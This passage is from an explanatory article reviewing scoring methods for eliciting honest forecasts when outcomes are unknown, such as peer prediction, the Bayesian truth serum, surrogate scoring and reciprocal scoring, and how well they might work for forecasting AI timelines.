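**Asking many questions can make honest answers earn the most.** Lehmann credits the idea to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). The organiser pays two experts when they agree on the same question and charges them when their answers to two different questions agree. With many independent training methods like the one in the example, honest experts agree 63% of the time about the same method and 50.5% of the time about different ones, so their average reward is 0.125. Experts who always say "yes" always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task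 Peer Prediction* extends the approach to questions with more than two answers.

An organiser with only one question about human-level AI can't make this comparison. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) instead designs payments under which truth-telling earns participants more than the other equilibria do. The organiser still has to know what participants believed beforehand.

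### When people start from different beliefs

In the example, every expert gave the method a 50% chance before examining it. This is the common-prior assumption that people start with the same beliefs and disagree only because they have received different private information. Peer prediction also requires the organiser to know those initial beliefs.

Suppose one expert started at 10% instead. Concluding "yes" raises this to only 23%, so the expert expects a colleague to say "yes" with probability 0.41. The organiser's formula assigns almost exactly that forecast to a report of "no". The expert therefore expects to lose 0.68 by saying "no" and 0.81 by honestly saying "yes", which gives them good reason to withhold the evidence that raised their estimate.

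Under the same payments, people who started below about 26% do best to say "no" and those who started above about 76% do best to say "yes", whatever they find. Reports from people with the strongest initial views would then show only which side they started on.

*Peer Truth Serum* shows that no method that takes a single report from each person can always reward honesty. Its argument applies, for example, to an expert who started at 27% and concluded "yes" and another who started at 78% and concluded "no". Both now give the method a 50% chance, and both expect a colleague to say "yes" with probability 0.55. If payments depend only on what people report, any given report has the same expected payment for both experts, so the payments can't make "yes" strictly best for one and "no" strictly best for the other.

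Miller and colleagues suggest asking people for their starting beliefs before they receive their information, so that the organiser can work out the right forecast for each person. This is practical for a restaurant review, since the organiser can ask before the meal. But AI researchers have already read about human-level AI, so it is too late to ask for their starting beliefs. The organiser can also estimate starting beliefs from earlier ratings of similar products, but there are no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to use.

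Srinivasan and colleagues build on a theorem by Robert Aumann. He proved that if people share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be equal. Well-known AI forecasters have published their timelines for years and remain decades apart, which is some evidence that they don't share a prior. Another possibility is that they don't revise their beliefs in the way the theorem assumes. Either explanation weakens the case for using these methods on timelines.

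### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, still assumes a common prior, but the organiser needn't know it. Each participant answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the participants will choose each answer. Written as a loss, the score of a participant who chose answer k is

ln(ȳₖ/x̄ₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(x̄ⱼ/yⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose k, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everybody's predictions of that share. In the second part, which adds up over all the possible answers j, yⱼ is the participant's own prediction for answer j. (Prelec reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and lets the organiser change the weight on the second part.)

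The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, using the relative entropy between the actual shares and the participant's predictions.

Suppose that 40% of participants say "yes" and 60% say "no", but everybody had predicted 25% and 75%. Lower scores are better. On the first part of the score, those who said "yes" get ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47 and those who said "no" get ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22. The wrong prediction adds 0.05 to everybody's score, so the totals are −0.42 for "yes" and 0.28 for "no". The "yes" group does better because its answer was more common than predicted.

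An honest person should expect their answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predict on average. This is because, with a common prior, holding an opinion is evidence that others hold it. In the training-method example, experts who concluded "yes" predict that 66% of their colleagues will say "yes", while those who concluded "no" predict 41%. A "yes" expert therefore thinks the average prediction for "yes" will be too low, and a "no" expert thinks the same about "no".

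In a large group, an expert who concluded "yes" expects −0.08 on the first part of the score by saying so and 0.37 by lying. An expert who concluded "no" expects −0.12 by saying so and 0.29 by lying. The organiser can calculate everyone's score without knowing that the method had a 50% chance or that experts are right 80% or 70% of the time.

According to *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), the theoretical guarantee holds only as the group becomes very large. Lehmann lists later versions that work with two or three people. The answers must also be categories, so an organiser who wants a date has to ask about ranges of dates.

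Honesty is not the only equilibrium here either. If everybody says "yes" when they mean "no" and vice versa, and swaps their predictions too, the scores are the same as if everybody had been honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of methods in which the organiser doesn't know the prior, honesty can never score strictly higher than every such relabelling. An organiser who sees only the reports can't tell a group that swapped its answers from an honest group with the opposite opinions.

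People are unlikely to coordinate on a swap that doesn't raise their scores. Lehmann worries more that some dishonest equilibria give scores at least as high as honesty does. When the two parts are weighted equally, as in the formula above, all participants' scores always add up to zero, so colluders can gain only if others lose.

Most experiments test the effect of telling participants that honesty will earn them the most, because hardly anybody could work out from the formula how to answer. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably makes reports more accurate.

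Two studies in the review compared what people said they would give to a good cause with what others gave when the money was real. Weaver and Prelec (2013) measured the share of earnings that people donated, and Barrage and Lee (2010) measured the share of students who voted to donate.

| Study | Real money | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical, with the promise that honesty pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
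| Weaver and Prelec | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) gave online participants a reason to lie by asking them to report coin tosses and dice rolls, and paying more for heads and high numbers. They couldn't check any single report, but they knew how often heads should come up. The promise of a truth-serum reward brought the reports closer to the distribution expected from honest reports. But Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the promise made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, where people presumably had little reason to lie.

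These results would look much the same if the organiser had made the promise and then paid everybody at random. The promise may also be false, since honest answers earn the most only if everybody else is honest and shares the prior. One experiment in Weaver and Prelec's paper tests the formula itself. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody promised them that honesty would earn the most, but they saw their score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items as the survey went on.

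The truth serum worked badly when Zhou and colleagues (2019) used it to score experts' long-range forecasts of energy prices. The experts chose among seven ranges of price change. Those who predicted that the Australian oil price would rise by 11% to 25% scored well, as did those who predicted 51% or more, but those who predicted 26% to 50% got a negative score. Lehmann says this makes no sense and must mean that the method's assumptions failed. The formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels, so the 26% to 50% range gets no credit for lying between two high-scoring answers.

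### Choice matching

In choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues offer as an easier method to explain, participants answer the multiple-choice question and also do a second task that the organiser can score. The standard task is to predict how many other people will give each answer. A participant's loss is

λ × own loss on the task + (1 − λ) × average loss of the others who gave the same answer,

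where the organiser chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1. By choosing an answer, a participant joins a group and shares its results on the task.

In the training-method example, an expert who concluded "yes" predicts that 66% of the others will say "yes". If the organiser scores these predictions by their squared error, the expert expects a loss of 0.050 when the group is large and everyone else answers honestly. Experts who concluded "no" predict 41%, and the "yes" expert expects those predictions to have a loss of 0.113. With λ at one half, the "yes" expert expects to lose 0.050 by answering honestly and 0.081 by answering "no".

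The proof assumes a common prior, which the organiser needn't know. It also assumes that people who give the same honest answer expect roughly the same things of the others, and that people who give different answers expect different things. Each participant receives a score only if the others have chosen every possible answer at least once. The method needs at least two more people than there are answers, so four are enough for a yes-or-no question. For a question with a separate answer for each year from 2027 to 2100, the organiser would need at least 76 people, and every year would need at least one person to choose it.

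Relabelling remains possible and earns the same as honest answers. But if people with the same opinion use the same strategy, Cvitanić and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium, in which anybody who deviates does worse, is either honest or a relabelling of honest answers. Everyone always saying "yes" can't be a strict equilibrium, because nobody chooses "no" and everybody gets zero whatever they say. The organiser should pay a fee and deduct losses from it, so that zero is a bad result.

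**The second task can be a forecast that resolves soon.** Lehmann gives the example of asking what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and scoring a forecast of whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. A sceptic who expects the company to miss the milestone wants to be grouped with other sceptics, so they have a reason to give a low figure for 2100.

This method suits AI timelines only if each forecaster's near-term forecast is close to those of people who share their long-range view. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2028 milestone a 70% chance but expects progress to stall before human-level AI. People who expect human-level AI before 2050 give the milestone 65%, while those who expect it later give 20%. Joining the "later" group, which is the honest choice, adds 0.25 to the expected Brier loss that the forecaster shares with the group, while joining the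 "before 2050" group adds only 0.0025. The method would therefore lead this forecaster to misreport the long-range belief that the organiser wanted to learn.

An experiment in Warsaw had the same difficulty. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels, and used a donation to reforestation as the second task. Lehmann reports that only 54% of people in a survey thought the two would rise together, and 25% thought one would rise as the other fell. Choice matching raised the average amount people said they would pay. Nobody knows what they would have paid, so the result doesn't show whether they became more honest. Participants also said they understood the survey less well.

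### Honest answers can still be wrong

All these methods aim to make people report what they believe, but none of them checks whether the belief is true. The training-method example compared a method that works with one that is a dead end. The calculations would be the same if the two cases were instead that a persuasive but mistaken essay had reached most of the experts, and 80% said "yes", or that it hadn't, and 30% did. An expert convinced by the essay would still expect to lose 0.64 by saying so and 0.77 by lying, so the reports would be honest even if the training method were a dead end.

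Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If a thousand experts each examined the method independently, we could tell from their answers whether it worked, because about 800 would say "yes" if it did and about 300 if it didn't. If they all relied on the same essay, the thousandth answer would add almost nothing. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so their errors are probably closer to shared than independent.

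Carvalho and colleagues say that honesty and accuracy go together in their model of peer review, because reviews converge on a manuscript's quality as the number of honest reviewers grows. But the model defines quality as the distribution from which honest reviews come, so it can't represent a mistake that all the reviewers share. In their experiment, though, rewarding agreement between pairs of reviewers produced more accurate reviews than paying no reward.

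An expert can profit from knowing how other people go wrong. Suppose an expert concludes that the training method is a dead end, but knows that an impressive demonstration has made colleagues 80% likely to say "yes". Under the peer-prediction payments, the expert would lose 0.82 on average by reporting "no" and only 0.55 by reporting "yes". Miller and colleagues recognise this problem and compare the expert to an employee who says what the boss is likely to think. Their best remedy is to ask the expert about everything that would help to predict the other person's report, including what colleagues with a different background will say.

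Consensus payments can still improve accuracy by persuading people to work harder. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), which Lehmann describes, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had selected. They could do an unpaid chore to see a marble from the selected box. People who earned money for a correct guess did the most chores, people whose pay depended on other participants' guesses did fewer, and people on fixed pay did the fewest. Those who did more chores guessed more accurately. Each marble was evidence about both the right answer and what others would guess, which isn't always true of research into a distant forecast.

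The organiser can sometimes also use the pattern of answers to work out which one is right. Prelec and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that the organiser should choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if most people reject it. If people predicted that 25% would say "yes" and 40% did, the rule picks "yes". This makes sense when the minority knows something the majority doesn't, but an error that is spreading faster than people realise would also be more common than they predicted. In tests by Prelec's team, the rule was right more often than a majority vote, but Lehmann reports that it did little or no better than simpler methods in several later studies.

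Using consensus scores to tell good forecasters from bad ones is harder still. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) used simulations and real data from students who graded one another's work. Under most existing methods, a student's reward was a poor guide to how well they graded, and the methods that measured quality best were also the easiest to exploit. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods better at measuring quality and harder to exploit.

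Results from forecasting tournaments are more encouraging. Lehmann describes a study by Wang and colleagues (2021) that ranked past contestants with five consensus scores and kept only the top tenth. Combining their forecasts slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. Those contestants had forecast many questions that resolved fairly soon, and most had presumably tried to predict the outcomes, since the tournaments scored them on accuracy. A survey about 2060 that paid by consensus score would give them a reason to predict one another instead. How much that matters depends on whose reports the organiser scores them against. An average of many forecasts or the median of a skilled group should be a better standard than a single colleague's "yes" or "no".

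## Can ordinary scoring rules be applied to a stand-in for the truth?

When a question has no known outcome, an organiser can substitute another number, such as the average of all the forecasts, and apply the Brier score as usual. Researchers call the result a proxy score. If a forecaster reports r and the stand-in turns out to be Z, the loss is (r − Z)².

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects the other forecasts to average 30%. Their expected loss is

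E[(r − Z)²] = (r − E[Z])² + Var(Z),

where E[Z] is the value they expect the stand-in to have and Var(Z) is its variance, which measures how unsure they are about it. The forecaster can't change the variance, so they do best to report 30%. Reporting 60% would add 0.09 to their expected loss. Switching to log loss doesn't help, because the best report is still E[Z].

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that this score is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability. An unbiased stand-in can still differ from the true probability every time, and the real outcome is one example. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening expects the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, to average 0.6, although it never equals 0.6.

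The stand-in must also be unbiased given everything the forecaster knows. Suppose the stand-in is an average forecast that is ten points too high on half the questions and ten points too low on the rest. Its errors cancel out overall, but a forecaster who can tell the two kinds of question apart still expects the best score from reporting ten points above their true belief on the first kind and ten points below it on the second.

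### Why a plain average is biased

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads. Each forecaster privately tosses it once and then forecasts the next public toss. Someone who saw heads gives heads a 68% chance. They also think another forecaster has a 68% chance of having seen heads and forecasting 68%, and a 32% chance of having seen tails and forecasting 32%. They therefore expect the other forecaster's forecast, or the average of many others' forecasts, to be 56%. A proxy score would lead them to report 56% instead of 68%.

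The average is too cautious because each forecast reflects only one toss. If the coin favours heads, 80% of a large group say 68% and the rest say 32%, so the average is 61%. Yet all their tosses together would show that the right answer is 80%. A common remedy is to "extremise" the average, or push it away from 50%. Witkowski and colleagues do this by squaring the odds, which turns 61% into 71%. The forecaster who saw heads then expects the stand-in to be 62%, so squaring the odds removes about half the bias.

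Removing all of it here would mean raising the odds to the power of about 3.2. If everybody had watched the same toss, the plain average would already be right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Witkowski and colleagues squared the odds because that had worked best in earlier seasons of a forecasting tournament, where the outcomes were known, but there are no such earlier seasons for AI timelines.

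### How well do proxy scores pick the better forecaster?

The tournament was the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. Witkowski and colleagues took forecasts that people made in the first week of 98 questions from 2013 and 2014. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they found which forecaster had the better proxy score on up to 30 questions and which had the better score against the real outcomes on 30 others.

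When the researchers used proxy scores for one set of 30 questions and real outcomes for another, the same forecaster won on both sets 65% of the time. When they used real outcomes for both sets, the winners matched 71% of the time. Because 30 outcomes are an imperfect guide to skill, the researchers also estimated how often each method picked the more skilled forecaster. The estimates were 73% for proxy scores and 82% for outcomes, compared with 50% for guessing. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because an average forecast varies less than a yes-or-no result.

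This is good evidence that forecasters near the extremised consensus tended to be more accurate on questions of this kind. But the tournament scored contestants on outcomes, so they had no reason to aim for the consensus, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved if proxy scores had determined their pay. Witkowski and colleagues note that using the contestants' own forecasts as the stand-in brings back the dishonest equilibria of peer prediction.

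### Correcting for a biased stand-in

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, accept a biased stand-in and correct the score instead. Their stand-in, z, is a yes-or-no answer coded 1 or 0. It has two error rates: e₁ is the chance that it says "no" when the right answer is "yes", and e₀ is the chance that it says "yes" when the right answer is "no". If S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the ordinary losses for the two answers, the corrected losses are

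φ(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

φ(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

To check the correction, suppose the right answer is "yes". The stand-in is then 1 with probability 1 − e₁ and 0 with probability e₁. In the average, the S(r, 0) terms cancel, which leaves

(1 − e₁)φ(r, 1) + e₁φ(r, 0) = S(r, 1) × [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = S(r, 1).

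The same steps give S(r, 0) when the right answer is "no". The average corrected score therefore equals the score against the truth, so any proper score stays proper after the correction.

The forecaster who believes 60% might be scored against a stand-in that gives "no" for 60% of questions whose true answer is "yes", and "yes" for 15% of those whose true answer is "no". The forecaster then expects a "yes" from the stand-in with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15, which is 30%. Under the corrected Brier score, reporting 60% gives a loss of −0.32 if the stand-in gives "yes" and 0.48 if it gives "no". The expected loss is 0.24, the same as the forecaster would expect if scored against the truth. Reporting 30% would raise the expected loss to 0.33.

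The correction makes each score noisier. An honest report of 60% has an ordinary Brier loss of 0.16 or 0.36, a gap of 0.2, but the corrected losses are 0.8 apart. The gap widens as the stand-in gets closer to chance. It would be twenty times the original if the two error rates added up to 0.95. If they added up to exactly 1, the stand-in would contain no information and the formula would fail. A score that is right on average can therefore be badly wrong for one person. Burrell and Schoenebeck make the same point about grading, where an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

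### Estimating the error rates from forecasts alone

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a plan to use surrogate scores in a project that forecasts whether published studies will replicate. It identifies the remaining difficulty as finding a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. Liu and colleagues get both the stand-in and its error rates from the forecasts. For each question, they pick another forecaster at random and draw a "yes" with the probability that person reported. They estimate the error rates from how often such draws agree across many questions.

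Suppose the right answer is "yes" on 40% of the questions and the error rates are the ones above. A single draw is "yes" 25% of the time, two draws from different people are both "yes" 7.75% of the time, and three are all "yes" 2.76% of the time. If the draws were independent, two would both be "yes" only 6.25% of the time. The extra 1.5 points come from something that influences both people, which the method assumes is the truth. The three percentages give three equations, which the organiser can solve for the two error rates and the share of questions whose right answer is "yes".

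The equations have a second solution, in which 60% of the answers are "yes" and everybody has reported the reverse of what they believe. To choose between the two solutions, the organiser must know whether "yes" is the right answer to more than half of the questions.

With enough questions and forecasters, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do, provided each person uses the same strategy on every question and the others' average still contains some information about the truth. This result assumes that the questions are independent and similar in advance, and that the forecasters' private information is independent once the right answer is fixed. Forecasts of whether studies from the same journal will replicate might come close to meeting both assumptions. Peer prediction gives a weaker guarantee, because honesty is best there only if the others are honest too.

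The number of questions needed can be large. In the example, an organiser who drew one pair of answers on each of 100 questions would typically misjudge the 1.5-point excess by about two points. Reducing the typical error to half a point would take about 1,500 questions. Drawing more pairs per question would help, but the estimate would still depend on which questions happened to have "yes" as the answer.

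### Fourteen datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of answers to yes-or-no questions. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from another US government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. MIT researchers had collected the other seven, on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. In nine of the 14 sets, forecasters' surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with their scores against the truth, whether the scoring rule was the Brier score, log loss or a third rule.

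The surrogate scores were about 20% too low, which made forecasters look more accurate than they were. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, because the method counts agreement as evidence of accuracy even when people agree because they made the same mistake. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, all the methods did worse, and proxy scores had the highest correlations in more datasets than surrogate scores did.

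*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used such scores to decide whose forecasts to trust. On versions of the same 14 datasets, the researchers ranked people by five scores that don't use outcomes, including proxy and surrogate scores. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-ranked people who had answered it, using ten people or a tenth of all participants, whichever was more. The table shows the average accuracy across the datasets, and lower is better in both columns. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% gets 0.5.

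| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the people with the best surrogate scores | 0.225 | 0.388 |
| Average of the people with the best proxy scores | 0.230 | 0.373 |
| Average of everybody | 0.290 | 0.453 |
| Extremised average of everybody | 0.317 | 0.578 |
| Statistical model that infers the answers | 0.315 | 0.701 |

Selecting people by surrogate score cut the Brier score by 22% and log loss by 14% relative to the plain average. The selected group's Brier score was significantly better than the plain average's on eight datasets and significantly worse on one. All five scores selected many of the same people, and the resulting forecasts did not differ significantly. Correcting for bias seems to matter more for keeping people honest than for ranking people who are already honest.

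**The gains were small or absent where people had answered fewer questions.** In one Hybrid Forecasting Competition dataset, the people with the best surrogate scores got a Brier score of 0.188, slightly worse than the 0.184 for everybody. Wang and colleagues suggest that this competition had too few forecasts per person to measure skill well. Its datasets averaged about 28 to 37, compared with 40 to 62 in the Good Judgment datasets.

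In one of the MIT datasets, selection turned a mediocre average into one worse than guessing, raising the Brier score from 0.473 for everybody to 0.522 for the selected group. The majority had been right on 62% of the questions in that dataset, compared with 90% to 96% in the Good Judgment datasets. But selection doesn't always fail when the majority is often wrong. In another MIT dataset, the majority was right only 58% of the time, and selection still improved the Brier score from 0.452 to 0.359.

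Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, study a related problem in which an organiser repeatedly chooses an expert to follow and never learns who was right. They suggest applying their work to long-term forecasting, since the organiser could adjust the experts' weights before any outcomes arrive. They warn that checking experts against the raw majority favours whoever repeats the majority's opinion. In their basic model, the consensus only has to be better than a random guess, but the weaker its link with the truth, the more questions the organiser needs.

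### Markets that pay according to a later forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues need only one question, because their stand-in is the forecast of someone better informed than the people being scored. In the coin example, suppose the first forecaster sees heads and honestly reports 68%. A second forecaster sees this report and then tosses the coin, forecasting 76% if it lands heads and 50% if it lands tails. The first forecaster gives heads a 68% chance and tails a 32% chance, so they expect the second forecast to average 68%, the same as their own. The forecast of someone who knows everything you know, and more, is unbiased from your point of view.

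In their self-resolving prediction market, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast serves as the stand-in, Z. A trader who moved the market's forecast from p to r receives

Z ln(r/p) + (1 − Z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)),

which is the improvement in log loss measured against the last forecast. (This is a payment, so higher is better.) Someone who moved the forecast from 40% to 50% gains 0.10 if the last forecast is 70% and loses 0.06 if it is 30%. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after their reports.

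**Without that gap, a trader could score better by lying.** Suppose the market stands at 50% and a trader who has learned almost nothing reports 90%. If the next trader believes this report, has little evidence of their own and turns out to be the last, Z stays near 90% and the liar gains about 0.37. An honest report would have gained almost nothing. But if enough well-informed traders arrive in between, the last forecast will be close to 0% or 100%, depending on the truth. The liar considers these two outcomes equally likely, and so expects to lose 0.51.

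Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough traders with independent information report between each paid trader and the end of the market. The number needed depends on how well informed the traders are. By the paper's formula, 12 later reports are enough if the traders are as well informed as the experts in the training-method example. If one trader's evidence is right 95% of the time and everyone else's is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to about 220, because it takes many weak reports to outweigh a false one from a trader whom others have good reason to believe.

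The proof also assumes that traders are rational, don't mind risk and share a prior, and that their private information is independent once the truth is fixed. These are close to the assumptions behind ordinary prediction markets. If everybody repeats the current forecast, nobody improves on it and so nobody earns anything. This removes the reward for empty agreement found in simpler forms of peer prediction. The market doesn't stop traders from all swapping "yes" and "no", however. Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically and consider experiments the most important next step.

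### Applying these methods to AI timelines

Surrogate scoring needs many independent questions, but human-level AI will arrive on only one date. An organiser could ask about each year separately, but those questions wouldn't be independent, because the same date would resolve them all. Questions about different AI milestones are linked too. If a forecaster's scores on 100 questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, their average is only about as precise as the average of three independent scores.

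Shared errors are a more serious problem because asking more questions doesn't remove them. With surrogate scoring, as with peer prediction, the organiser can't distinguish the truth from a persuasive mistake. They would see the same three percentages if the right answers had no influence on the forecasters and if a popular but worthless argument favoured "yes" on 40% of the questions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee honest forecasts without outcome data if forecasters can coordinate using information unrelated to the truth. Wang and colleagues advise caution when people discuss questions before answering, or when the forecasters are computer models trained on similar data. Both situations are common in AI forecasting, where people debate timelines in public and tournaments now include language models.

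It is also hard to know whether the consensus on timelines is better than chance, since the majority's good record in the Good Judgment data comes from questions that resolved within a year. The consensus in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. New evidence may justify the change, but a score against the 2016 consensus would have treated someone who said 2042 that year as 19 years off, even though the same answer would have matched the consensus in 2024.

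A self-resolving market seems better suited to a single distant date, since it needs many informed people rather than many questions. It would also reward forecasters who correctly expect opinion to move toward their view. But later traders can correct a false report only if they bring independent evidence, and 12 traders who have all read the same papers may add little more than one. An employee of a leading AI company is also in much the same position as the trader who is right 95% of the time, because outsiders have reason to believe the employee's forecast but few means of checking it.

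These scores might be more useful on near-term AI questions, where an organiser can ask hundreds and pick out promising forecasters before any of the questions resolve. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that skill measured in this way carries over to other kinds of question. They ranked people on yes-or-no questions and used the rankings to choose whose forecasts to average on questions with three or more possible answers. When they ranked people by surrogate scores, the resulting average had a significantly better Brier score than the plain average in four of six datasets and a significantly worse one in none. But both kinds of question came from the same tournaments and resolved over similar periods. Giving more weight to the 2050 forecasts of people picked on near-term questions would assume that their skill also extends over decades.

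## Does asking forecasters to predict one another give accurate forecasts?

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can ever answer, such as what a rejected policy would have done, and questions whose answers are decades away. An organiser recruits people with good records on earlier questions and divides them into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each person's loss is (f − M)², where f is their forecast and M is the other team's median, so the organiser can calculate it as soon as the forecasts are in.

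This is a proxy score, so honesty is the best strategy only for people who expect the other team's median to match their own belief. Karger and colleagues think skilled forecasters will expect roughly this, because the teams can't agree on an answer in advance and each expects the other to research the question properly. The answer that good research leads to is then the natural one for both to give. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, calls the most accurate answer the stable "Schelling point", a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too.

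### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the idea with three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number and nothing otherwise. If Anna and Bob are going to say 0, Charlie can win only by saying 0. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so all three answers are equilibria, and 0 takes the least effort. The organiser doesn't know that careful work leads to 500 million, so they can't rule out 0 or 100 million.

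This changes if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who. Bob and Charlie can then win only by giving the answer that modelling leads to, so they do the modelling too if the prize is worth the effort. The high-effort answer becomes the only equilibrium, even with a million forecasters.

This depends on the all-or-nothing prize, which nobody wins unless a million people all agree with Anna. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend scoring people against a median, which one person's answer hardly changes. If eleven members of a twelve-person team answer 100 million and Anna answers 500 million, the median is still 100 million, so everybody on the other team does best to answer 100 million. Hard workers would have to make up more than half of a team to remove the lazy equilibrium.

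The argument also assumes that careful people all reach the same number, but that number could be wrong. If the standard way of modelling pandemics ignored laboratory accidents, Anna, Bob and Charlie would converge on a figure that left out that risk.

### Four worries and the replies to them

Karger and colleagues discuss four reasons why forecasters might not give honest, careful answers. One is that a forecaster may expect the other team to be biased. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics, for example, scores best by giving an optimistic forecast too. Karger and colleagues respond to this problem by using only people with strong records. Superforecasters, so named for their high accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, were well calibrated on subjects ranging from elections to simulated societies, so a forecaster has no obvious reason to expect them to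 lean one way. To find such people, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe starting with thousands of forecasters, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the best 2%.

Forecasters with excellent general records can still share a bias on one subject. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Under reciprocal scoring,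 someone who thought the first benchmark result had a 40% chance, and who knew how superforecasters thought about AI, would have done best to report about 9%.

A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues imagine an untranslated article in an uncommon language. To score well, a forecaster who has read it should ignore it if the other team has probably missed it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

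That figure is the chance that nobody finds the article, but the forecaster is trying to predict the team's median. About five of the 50 would find it, and the median wouldn't move very far unless they persuaded most of the others. If they kept it to themselves, the chance of more than half the team finding it independently would be less than one in a trillion. The figure also depends heavily on the team's size and each person's chance of finding the article. With twelve people per team, as in Karger and colleagues' own tournament, the chance that everybody misses it is 28%. With 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it, that chance is 61%. An AI company's unpublished results would be even harder to find.

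The other two worries are laziness and collusion. Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who care about their reputation among teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion, and holding a side contest in which outside judges grade the forecasters' reasoning. These measures should help, but they would help with any scoring rule, because they work by supervising people or grading their arguments.

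A forecaster needs only one friend on the other team to collude. To guard against this, the organiser can keep the teams' membership secret, monitor how people reach their answers, or use more than two teams and score each person against the other teams combined. None of these measures stops teams from coordinating without communicating. For example, if everybody knows the latest median from a well-known survey, both teams can report it.

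### What happens when everybody starts from the same estimate

Karger and colleagues support the method with a mathematical model, adapted from one by Myatt and Wallace. It calls the best possible forecast θ. Each forecaster's research produces an estimate s, which is θ plus a random error that gets smaller with effort. Forecasters want to be close to θ, with weight α, and close to the average of the others' forecasts, with weight π, which the organiser controls through the size of the prize. A forecaster then does best to report

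f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(A)] / (α + π),

where E(θ) and E(A) are what they expect θ and the others' average to be.

The model assumes that every value of θ seemed equally likely before anybody did any research, so E(θ) is s. If the others report their own estimates, the average of a large group is θ, so E(A) is also s, and the forecaster reports s. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and a larger prize makes research more worthwhile.

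People who forecast AI timelines don't start with a blank page. They know the published surveys and know that everyone else knows them. The following calculation, which is not in Karger and colleagues' paper, adds a shared starting estimate m and leaves the rest of the model alone. An honest forecaster now moves only a fraction k of the way from m to s:

E(θ) = m + k(s − m).

The fraction is close to 1 if the research is much more reliable than the starting estimate, and close to 0 if it is much less reliable. Suppose the other forecasters each move a fraction c. Their average will be m + c(θ − m), and our forecaster expects that to be m + ck(s − m). Putting both expectations into the formula for f shows that our forecaster should move a fraction (αk + πck)/(α + π). In equilibrium everybody moves the same fraction, so this must equal c, which gives

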